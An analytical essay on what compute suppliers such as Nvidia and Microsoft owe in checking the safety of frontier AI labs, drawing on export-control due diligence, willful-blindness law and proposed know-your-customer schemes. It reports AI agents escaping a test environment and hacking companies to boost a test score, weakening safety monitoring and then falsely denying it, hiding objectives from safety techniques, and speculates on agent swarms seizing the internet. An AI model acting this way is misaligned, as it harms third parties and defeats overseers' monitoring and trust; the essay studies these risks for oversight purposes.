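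The strength of this argument depends on the rights that come with the stake. According to court documents that became public in 2025, Google's 14 percent stake in Anthropic carried no voting rights, no board seat and no right to observe board meetings. Such a stake gives Google a reason to care about Anthropic's conduct but little power over it beyond what Google has as a cloud provider. These limits also have a benefit, because a lab would have reason to worry if its competitors could vote on its plans.

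Microsoft has had more influence over OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning to Microsoft, by far the company's largest investor. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it controlled OpenAI's compute and could hire its staff. It used that power to restore the management it had invested in, not to make the lab more cautious, though some people think the outcome was good for OpenAI.

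The two companies also had a joint board that was supposed to approve the most capable models before either company deployed them. This gave Microsoft a means of influence that most investors don't get. Yet in late 2022 Microsoft itself did not wait for the board's approval before testing a version of GPT-4 with users in India.

A guarantor's best chance to influence a lab comes before it signs. Nvidia used that chance in Ohio to obtain the exclusive right to supply chips. The terms it has disclosed concern chips, leases, power and credit, and none requires OpenAI to do anything about safety. Kress told analysts in November that Nvidia examines a company's strength and its plans "very deeply" before helping to finance a data center. That review could also cover how the company tests its models.

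After signing, a guarantor has less power than an ordinary seller. SB Energy's lenders will rely on Nvidia's promise for up to 20 years, so Nvidia can't withdraw it if OpenAI does something alarming. Nvidia's remaining influence comes from decisions it hasn't yet made. For example, it alone can decide whether to support the second half of the campus.

Anyone who claims that a supplier's stake in an AI developer improves safety should show that the supplier has used it to do so. Without that evidence, the supplier is in the same position as someone who joins a reckless company and promises to raise safety concerns.

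### Why it gets harder to refuse

Financial ties can also make a supplier less willing to stop supplying. A chipmaker might learn that a lab has become dangerously careless just as the lab orders another $10 billion of chips. If its only tie to the lab is selling it chips, and other customers are waiting, the chipmaker can sell the same chips to one of them instead. Refusing the order would be awkward, and the chipmaker may lose a customer, but it would lose little else.

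Now suppose the chipmaker has also guaranteed the $20 billion site in the earlier example and owns $30 billion of the lab's shares, which would lose a third of their value if the chips didn't arrive.

Fall in the value of the shares: $30 billion ÷ 3 = $10 billion

Payment if the lab fails and the site sells for $14 billion: $6 billion

Refusing to deliver the chips could now cost the supplier $16 billion, although the lab is as dangerous as before. Executives who approved the investment would also have to admit a mistake. They can still refuse, but they have a strong reason to believe the lab's assurances and to ask fewer questions. Heim and colleagues had a similar worry about cloud providers with close financial ties to labs.

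The supplier could sell its shares before deciding, but not always quickly. At the end of July, short-term restrictions limited the sale of $36.9 billion of Nvidia's shares in publicly traded companies. Selling would also end any influence the shares gave the supplier, and the buyer might care less about safety.

A supplier that owns stakes in several competing labs could be slightly more willing to refuse to supply a careless one. If it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, it loses less when one falls behind, because the other may gain. But it wouldn't be more willing to slow all the labs down, as people who fear a race between them would want, because all its stakes would lose value at once and its own sales would fall.

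The $16 billion is a weak excuse for a supplier in this position, because it chose to buy the shares and sign the guarantee and could see that doing so would make refusing more expensive. A judge who invests in a company and then finds it painful to rule against it gets no sympathy, because the judge should have avoided the investment or should now let somebody else decide the case. A chipmaker can't easily hand its decisions to somebody else, but it can still avoid the conflict by selling chips for cash.

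## Do AI companies' warnings of catastrophe put their suppliers on notice?

A supplier that owns part of a lab has financial reasons not to ask how dangerous the lab's work is. Suppliers have heard the labs' warnings anyway. By the end of 2026, the labs had told the public, the US government and their own investors that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe. But a warning counts as notice only if it makes the recipient answerable for what they do next or obliges them to inquire.

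### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and willful blindness

A driver has actual knowledge that her brakes are failing if a mechanic tells her so and she believes him. She has constructive knowledge if nobody tells her but the brakes have been grinding loudly for weeks. A reasonable driver would have had them tested, so the law treats her as if she knew what the test would have shown. She is willfully blind if she suspects the brakes are failing and cancels her appointment at the garage to avoid confirming it.

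The US Supreme Court set out a test for willful blindness in a 2011 patent case. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The justices held that a willfully blind person must believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. By this test, a chipmaker's managers are merely careless if they never think about AI safety, but they would be willfully blind if they believed a lab was very likely reckless and told their staff not to open its safety reports.

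Unlike Tesch, a lab's supplier can know only of a risk, but it can either find out how well the lab controls that risk or avoid finding out.

### The warnings so far

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also signed, as did two senior Google executives, James Manyika and Marian Croak. Nobody from Amazon had signed when the statement came out, according to CIO Dive. Microsoft and Google can't say that only outsiders held this view, but the signatories didn't name any lab or explain how extinction might happen.

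The warnings became more concrete on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

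A week later, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that AI's abilities will grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the work, as Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

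By that evening 1,134 people had signed, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, so at most 18 worked for Microsoft or Amazon. One of the Google signatories was a security chief in its cloud business.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He thought that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. Few warnings about AI are as specific as his worry that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

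On September 29, Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other companies.

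By mid-October, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. On October 20 it added an account of two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

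METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review that day of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared, after seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

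This should worry suppliers more than anything in the 2023 statement. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the additional compute that suppliers sell will tend to remove that protection.

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. They also warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

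That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside the labs, and limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI. He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed some of its training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### What Anthropic told its investors

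Anthropic gave its most formal warning on October 26, in the prospectus for its sale of shares. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

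Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal beyond finishing their assigned tasks.

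Some suppliers are also investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with almost no voting rights, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". These presumably include the cloud and chip companies that have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A supplier that owns such shares cannot plausibly claim that it never read the prospectus.

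### Does hearing a warning amount to knowing?

Critics of the suppliers can argue that they can't plead ignorance after a catastrophe, because they heard their customers say that the product may be catastrophic and kept supplying them.

Microsoft, Google and Nvidia can't deny that they have been warned. But a supplier may honestly think a warning is false, or believe it and still think the lab is doing nothing wrong. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation could be fatal isn't confessing to malpractice. Likewise, the labs have admitted that their work is dangerous, but a supplier is complicit only if the danger is unjustified, which the labs have not admitted.

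The surgeon's warning still means that the hospital providing the operating theater should check that she is qualified and that the patient has agreed. If it lets anyone who asks operate, it can't defend itself by saying that all surgery is risky. Compute suppliers have more reason to check than the hospital, because most of the people frontier AI might harm haven't agreed to the risk.

### Are the warnings too vague or too convenient?

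A warning can be too general to give anyone a reason to act. Wine bottles in the United States carry a government health warning, but glassmakers don't treat it as information about a particular winery. The 2023 statement is nearly as general. A supplier that had read nothing else could reasonably have continued as before, perhaps after asking its largest customers what they thought of the statement.

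By October 2026, it was harder for suppliers to excuse themselves by saying the warnings were too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had each described break-ins by their own models, so their suppliers knew which customers had a problem and roughly what it was. There are also so few frontier labs that even a warning about all of them concerns only a handful of a chipmaker's largest customers.

Labs may benefit from warning of catastrophe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down. Warnings of enormous danger also suggest that the technology is very powerful, which may appeal to investors.

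The State of AI, a news site, argues that such warnings used to be easy advertising for Anthropic, but a prospectus is different because the company can be liable for what it tells investors. This is only partly right, because shareholders may sue a company for hiding a risk but have little reason to sue it for listing one that never comes true, so lawyers tend to list everything. The break-ins are better evidence because they are events a company would rather not have had to report.

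Some warnings have also gone against the interests of those who gave them. A lab that pauses or delays training loses time in a race with its competitors. In September an Anthropic researcher quit, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). State lawmakers with no AI company to promote called the models' recent behavior a "warning shot" in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Politicians have their own reasons to sound alarmed, and many of the lab employees who signed the July statement stand to gain from their employers' success. But the suspicion that a warning is marketing is a reason to look for independent evidence, not to assume that the warning is false. For example, Hugging Face was hacked regardless of what OpenAI gained by admitting it.

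### "We can manage the risk"

The labs' confidence gives suppliers a better defense. Amodei writes that with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI very small. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A chipmaker might reason that Anthropic understands its models better than any chipmaker could, so if Anthropic considers the work safe enough, its suppliers may too.

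People often rely on experts in this way, and usually they should. But a supplier that trusts a lab's judgment has to accept all of it, including the conditions attached. Amodei's assurance is conditional. He thinks the industry must slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and at the start of December 2026 no law or agreement required that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company as not intending to slow the frontier by itself, and he thinks it played down the danger in what it told investors. Anthropic did warn them that its models may improve faster than its safety measures.

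One lab's promise also isn't evidence of how another lab will behave. If OpenAI's executives did dismiss warnings from their own staff, its suppliers can't assume that it would stop when it should.

### How Huang and Nadella responded

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks people are too worried about AI. In October he described the fears as "growing pains" in a fast-growing industry and some of the concern as "self-imposed", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He believes people can control AI, partly by using other AI to monitor it, and so wants to speed up work on monitoring. Nvidia is also giving British researchers $250 million worth of computer time over five years to study AI safety, which is what the company earns in a little over eight hours at the rate of its latest quarter.

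Huang acknowledges the warnings but says they are exaggerated. That is at least the right kind of answer, because people can test it. He may be right that AI will be good at monitoring AI, but the two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring are a reason for doubt. He would be more convincing if he said what kind of incident would change his mind.

He also said that running such a company brings a responsibility that the young AI firms are "just growing into", which may have conceded more than he intended. If a car dealer said this about a customer's driving, most people would expect him to ask some questions before selling the customer a faster car.

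Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took the fears more seriously. On September 13, the weekend of Amodei's first essay, Nadella said that superintelligence must stay under human control and that anyone pursuing it must "help humanity" (Compton 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). He also called for wider access to AI and for businesses to have more control over the models they use.

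Nadella's answer seems the more responsible one, yet it may leave Microsoft more open to blame. Microsoft has agreed that control is essential, so it can't easily say that it saw no need to ask whether the labs on its servers have that control. If responsibility depended only on what executives believe, Huang could lower Nvidia's share of it by not believing the warnings. That would reward suppliers for being hard to convince, and those with the most money at stake would be the hardest to convince. Constructive knowledge avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable company would have found out. A sincere mistake still reduces blame, but by less when the mistake is profitable and easy to check.

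### Why disagreement is a reason to ask

Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the people who signed the July statement disagree too. This isn't necessarily a reason for suppliers to wait, because a question is often most worth asking while experts disagree about it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that selling chips to a careful lab benefits the world by $10 billion, selling them to a careless lab does $40 billion of expected damage, and refusing to sell does neither. Suppose also that the supplier would learn for certain which kind of lab it is dealing with if it asked.

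| Chance that the lab is careless | Best result without asking | Result after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | Sell: $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| 1 percent | Sell: $9.5 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 20 percent | Sell or refuse: $0 | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| 90 percent | Refuse: $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 100 percent | Refuse: $0 | $0 | Nothing |

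If a supplier sells without asking, an 80 percent chance of doing $10 billion of good and a 20 percent chance of doing $40 billion of harm give an expected benefit of zero. If it asks first, it can keep the good sales and avoid the bad ones. The answer has no value to a supplier that is already certain, and is most valuable to one that could reasonably go either way, as when it hears from experts who disagree.

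Real inquiries are less reliable. If the supplier would catch a careless lab only half the time, asking would be worth $4 billion at 20 percent, still far more than any investigation would cost. METR couldn't confidently rule out misalignment even with access to unpublished material, and a chipmaker is unlikely to do better. But it can ask narrower questions, such as whether a lab has fixed the weakness that let its agents escape, or whether outside evaluators have seen the incidents that the lab didn't publish. People who disagree about whether AI will end the world could still agree on the answers.

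The driver's case is similar. If one mechanic says her brakes are about to fail and another says they are fine, she doesn't know that they will fail, but she should still get a third opinion before she lends the car to a friend.

### Inquiry, precaution or stopping?

A supplier's duty to act grows as it learns more. General warnings from credible people are enough to oblige it to ask questions. All the large suppliers have had such warnings since 2023, though ASML can do less with them than a cloud provider can, because there are several companies between it and any lab.

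Reports of actual incidents also give suppliers reason to take precautions, at least cheap ones that would make sense even if the pessimists are wrong. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and onto the internet. A cloud provider that has read about this could offer every lab a set of machines for risky tests, with no physical connection to outside networks, and ask for an explanation from any lab that declined.

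A lab's warning alone isn't enough reason for a supplier to stop supplying it. If suppliers cut off every lab that spoke frankly about danger, labs would soon keep quiet, and the most secretive would get the most chips. OpenAI chose to publish many of its incidents, and a supplier that punished it for that would make everyone less safe. For the same reason, a supplier shouldn't give the benefit of the doubt to a lab that reports nothing, and should ask it the same questions it asks labs that do report.

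The supplier may honestly not know whether the lab is careful, but that would change if the lab refused to answer the supplier's questions. If the supplier already suspects that the lab is careless and agrees to stop asking so that the sale can go through, it is willfully blind, like the driver who cancels her appointment at the garage.

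## What must a supplier find out about its customers?

US export controls already prohibit exporters from deliberately staying ignorant about a buyer. These rules cover where goods go and who gets them, not how carefully a customer builds AI. But chip companies already work under them, and they show how much a government can reasonably expect a seller to find out.

### Red flags

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, publishes advice on know-your-customer checks. These checks cover who a buyer is, who owns or controls it, and what it will do with the product. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller must watch for red flags, meaning anything abnormal about a sale that suggests a forbidden user, use or destination. A seller that sees none can usually believe what the buyer says and has no general duty to check it.

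BIS gives more than two dozen examples of warning signs. In one, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. Others include a customer who won't say what the product is for, has hardly any business history, turns down routine installation and training, or offers cash for something so expensive that buyers normally finance it. A delivery address that belongs to a freight company is also a warning sign. Some newer examples apply directly to chips. A seller of advanced computing equipment should worry if it can't tell who will end up owning the goods, or if a new customer shares senior managers with a blacklisted company.

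A seller that sees a red flag has to ask about it and then reconsider everything it knows about the sale. If there is an innocent explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should drop the sale or take the facts to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and wait for an answer. If it ships anyway, BIS may conclude that it knew the sale was illegal.

A company can't escape this duty by avoiding suspicious information. BIS advises companies, "Do not self-blind," and gives the example of a firm that has its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the end use. Such a policy usually counts against the firm when BIS decides on a penalty. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a technician who notices something odd needs a way to tell a manager who can stop the sale.

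If ignorance were a complete defense, sellers who asked questions would lose business to sellers who didn't. The export regulations therefore define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's efforts to avoid the facts.

Some of Nvidia's critics think the law requires more than this. Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, writes that companies must question potential customers and verify what they are told. BIS requires this once there is a red flag, but not for an ordinary sale. Whether Nvidia neglected a legal duty therefore depends largely on what warning signs it had.

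### The Megaspeed affair

*The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had bought about $2 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia's chips. US investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of the most advanced chips to China in breach of export controls. Both companies deny wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

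On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the affair before the Senate Banking Committee. He said Nvidia became suspicious when its staff visited a Megaspeed site and the company wouldn't let them inspect some servers that were still in their boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list. Huang said he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips.

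A cloud company earns nothing from a server in a box, though unopened boxes could have an innocent explanation, such as a building still waiting for electricity. Refusing to let the supplier look inside is hard to explain. Nvidia did what BIS recommends if it stopped shipping at once, but probably not if it kept shipping for months. Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), gives no date for the visit or for the last shipment.

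Huang conceded to the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, that smuggling happens: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build servers and sell them to data centers and cloud providers. He also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers don't send chips to China (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*). Both statements could be true if the smugglers are further down the chain. But a complicated supply chain is a poor excuse in Megaspeed's case, because Nvidia's staff had been to the site.

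In his written testimony, Huang said he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer that it believed was diverting them to China or would do so. This denial is narrow, because a company could truthfully make it after noticing several warning signs and never asking about them, having formed no belief either way. Nothing in the testimony shows that Nvidia did this. But under the export rules, a seller can be liable even if it did not believe that its customer was diverting chips or would do so.

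Huang also told the senators he did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. He acknowledged recent media reports that raise further questions about the company and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

He had an undisclosed relationship with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, which began in late 2024 and so overlapped with the year he learned of the suspicions. This matters for vetting because employees may hesitate to report a customer who is close to their boss. Huang says he never gave her confidential information, and the general counsel did put Megaspeed on the no-ship list, so the relationship did not prevent that decision, though it may have delayed it. An executive with such a tie should tell the board and leave decisions about that customer to somebody else.

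No one has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, or that Nvidia knew or should have known. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify selling chips to China, but she did so in her opening statement, before he had answered any questions. CBS News reports that Warren noted at the hearing that President Trump has said the government has no evidence that anyone broke the law. This is only limited reassurance, because when Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he replied, "Not that I recall." The committee plans to question the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on December 17.

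### How Nvidia vets its buyers now

Nvidia began tightening its checks before the hearing. In July 2026 it drew up a list of approved buyers in Asia and investigated customers more closely in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that more than half of Nvidia's previous customers there did not make the list. They can reapply if they make changes. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company sent inspectors and telephoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine.

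A firm could presumably fail the check for keeping poor records, so this doesn't mean that half of the old customers were smugglers. But a seller can hardly ask a simpler question than whether a customer's business is genuine, and Nvidia apparently began asking it this thoroughly only under pressure from the US government.

In November Nvidia reportedly went further and told data-center customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This rule is easy to apply but crude. A company that earns 40 percent of its $10 billion revenue from Chinese customers would pass, and one that earns all of its $500 million from them would fail, even though the first may rent them far more compute.

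Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must also join a monitoring program if they want to be Nvidia's official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Huang testified that a new technology called Fleet Intelligence helps detect and prevent smuggling. He did not explain how it works, so outsiders can't judge how easily a smuggler could evade it.

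Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Its board has a new committee on national security and export controls, and the chief security officer will report directly to Huang. These changes should make it easier for a worried employee to find somebody senior who will listen. They will matter much more if the new officers can stop a large sale that the sales department wants.

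### When the customer rents the chips

A Chinese company that can rent a chip abroad doesn't have to smuggle one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese lab chips that nobody could legally ship to the lab.

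A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800:

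12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any indirect ownership by people in the restricted countries. This duty is stronger than the one in the older guidance because it applies even without a red flag. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four of the five while it worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*.

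When the US government licenses a chip sale to China, it relies partly on the buyer to keep forbidden users out. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the Chinese recipient to run "rigorous" checks to prevent those users from accessing the chips remotely. The buyer's promise needs checking as much as an end-use certificate does, but the seller is poorly placed to check who logs in to a computer in another country.

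### A lawful buyer with nothing to hide

Suppose an American lab orders 100,000 accelerators. It gives its real name, its owners are well known and it pays in the usual way. The chips will go to a site in Texas that inspectors may visit at any time. The lab truthfully says it will use them to train a model more capable than any yet built.

None of BIS's warning signs is present, and the chips will stay in the country. Nvidia could inspect the site, monitor every server and use location checks built into the chips, but it would learn only that the chips were where the lab said they would be. It still wouldn't know whether the lab had tested its last model properly or whether the lab's AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

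Governments designed export controls to keep technology away from adversaries, so a supplier can comply with them perfectly without asking whether its customers develop AI safely. Politicians also tend to overlook that question. At the hearing, Warren said the country needed "to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", then moved on to what the Chinese military might do with American chips. Scott's opening statement was also about China and smuggling.

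### Borrowing the idea from banks

A proposal by Egan and Heim would have gone somewhat further. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues that the US government should require cloud companies and other compute providers to check their largest customers much as banks check theirs. A provider would verify that the customer was a registered company and identify its directors and anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. It would ask in general terms what the compute was for and watch for changes. If a customer said it was answering the public's requests but its usage looked like training a model, the provider would ask why. The provider would also report high-risk customers to the government.

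Egan and Heim add that confirming that every customer is a real legal entity would help prevent a runaway AI system from renting computers to copy itself onto. That risk sounds less like science fiction than it may have in 2023, now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment and reached the internet.

The history of banking suggests that such rules need enforcement. For more than a decade after 1972, American regulators did not enforce a law that required banks to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive, and many split their cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. Congress had to make this practice a crime.

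A lab could likewise divide its work among several cloud providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this, but they warn that antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another. They also accept that a provider can't easily verify what a customer says about its plans.

Egan and Heim say little about safety itself in their proposal. They suggest that a provider might confirm that a lab follows safe development practices, but only if the government turns the labs' voluntary promises into law. A cloud company doesn't need to wait for that. It already asks its largest customers detailed questions about their finances and electricity needs, and no law prevents it from asking how they test their models.

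The cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 was weaker, because its identity checks and reports covered only foreign customers. It would have required nothing of a provider that hosted an American lab. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order that the reports were based on. The November 2026 rule deals with some of the same customers by controlling the chips in overseas data centers.

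### What a compute threshold can reveal

Egan and Heim would apply their checks only to customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, which a provider can work out from its billing records. The best-known threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the 2023 order that Trump revoked. Suppose that a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is realistic for a recent accelerator in a well-run training job, and that a lab uses 10,000 of them:

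10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The lab would reach the threshold in less than 12 days with 100,000 chips, but would need more than three years with 1,000. Universities and small companies could not afford that much compute, so the threshold does not affect them.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is far higher than the limit for Chinese customers. The 760 H100s in the November rule would need about 12 years to perform that many operations if they ran at 34 percent of their top speed, the rate Heim and colleagues assumed for a training run. A data center abroad must therefore investigate who owns a Chinese customer that uses only a small fraction of the computing power an American lab can use before anyone has to ask about safety.

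But a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for each model would now miss much of the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Kaplan thinks better methods have improved models more than extra compute has in recent years, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

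Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a lab that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Each time the threshold was lowered, it would also cover more companies that do nothing dangerous. Egan and Heim foresaw this problem and recommended regular reviews.

A threshold for a customer's total use would work better than one for each model. A lab with 100,000 chips might never use 10²⁶ operations on a single model, but it would still pass that total within two weeks. A company that only runs finished models for the public would pass it too, which would be a minor nuisance if customers over the threshold only had to answer some questions. A provider would be wrong to use the threshold to decide which labs are dangerous, because the amount of compute a lab uses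 doesn't measure how careful it is.

### What should a safety check examine?

The suppliers of the leading labs know who their customers are, so they don't need a threshold to identify them. They can ask the labs directly how they manage the danger.

A supplier could begin with the lab's tests of its newest model. It should ask which dangerous abilities the lab tested for, who ran the tests, and whether they ran them before the lab's own staff began using the model or only before the public did. The timing matters because a model can cause harm inside a lab months before its release. The supplier should also ask what the lab changed because of the results. If a lab has run hundreds of tests and never delayed or altered anything in response, either its models have been unusually harmless or it doesn't act on the results.

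The supplier should also ask who can stop a model that misbehaves, how long that takes and whether the lab has rehearsed it. OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, so the supplier should ask whether a model could tamper with the system that monitors it. Labs increasingly use their models to do AI research, so a supplier might ask how much of that work a person reviews. It should also find out how the lab protects its models from theft, because a stolen model can end up with someone who uses it less carefully than the lab did.

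A supplier should also find out about the people in charge of the lab, including whether anyone can delay a release against the chief executive's wishes and what happened to the last employee who raised an alarm.

BIS's warning signs can be adapted for this purpose. No government has published a list like the one in the right-hand column.

| Warning sign in a buyer of exports | Similar warning sign in a lab |
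|---|---|
| Won't say what the product is for | Won't describe its newest model's abilities, even in confidence |
| Declines routine installation and training | Declines outside testing that its competitors accept |
| Has little business background | Orders a huge cluster but has hardly any safety or security staff |
| Orders something that doesn't fit its business | Uses far more compute than its stated plans require |
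| Gives evasive answers about re-export | Gives evasive answers about incidents it hasn't published |

Any of these could have an innocent explanation. A new lab, for instance, may still be hiring its security staff. As with exports, the supplier should ask the customer and then reconsider what it knows.

BIS's ban on self-blinding would be useful here too. Engineers from cloud and chip companies work closely with the labs, and they may hear that a model has tried to evade its monitors. A supplier that told its engineers not to pass this on would be acting like an exporter whose sales staff stop customers from mentioning the end use. The labs have a good reason for some secrecy, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with the labs they host. To address this, a small team at the supplier could receive safety information and keep it from the people who build the supplier's own models.

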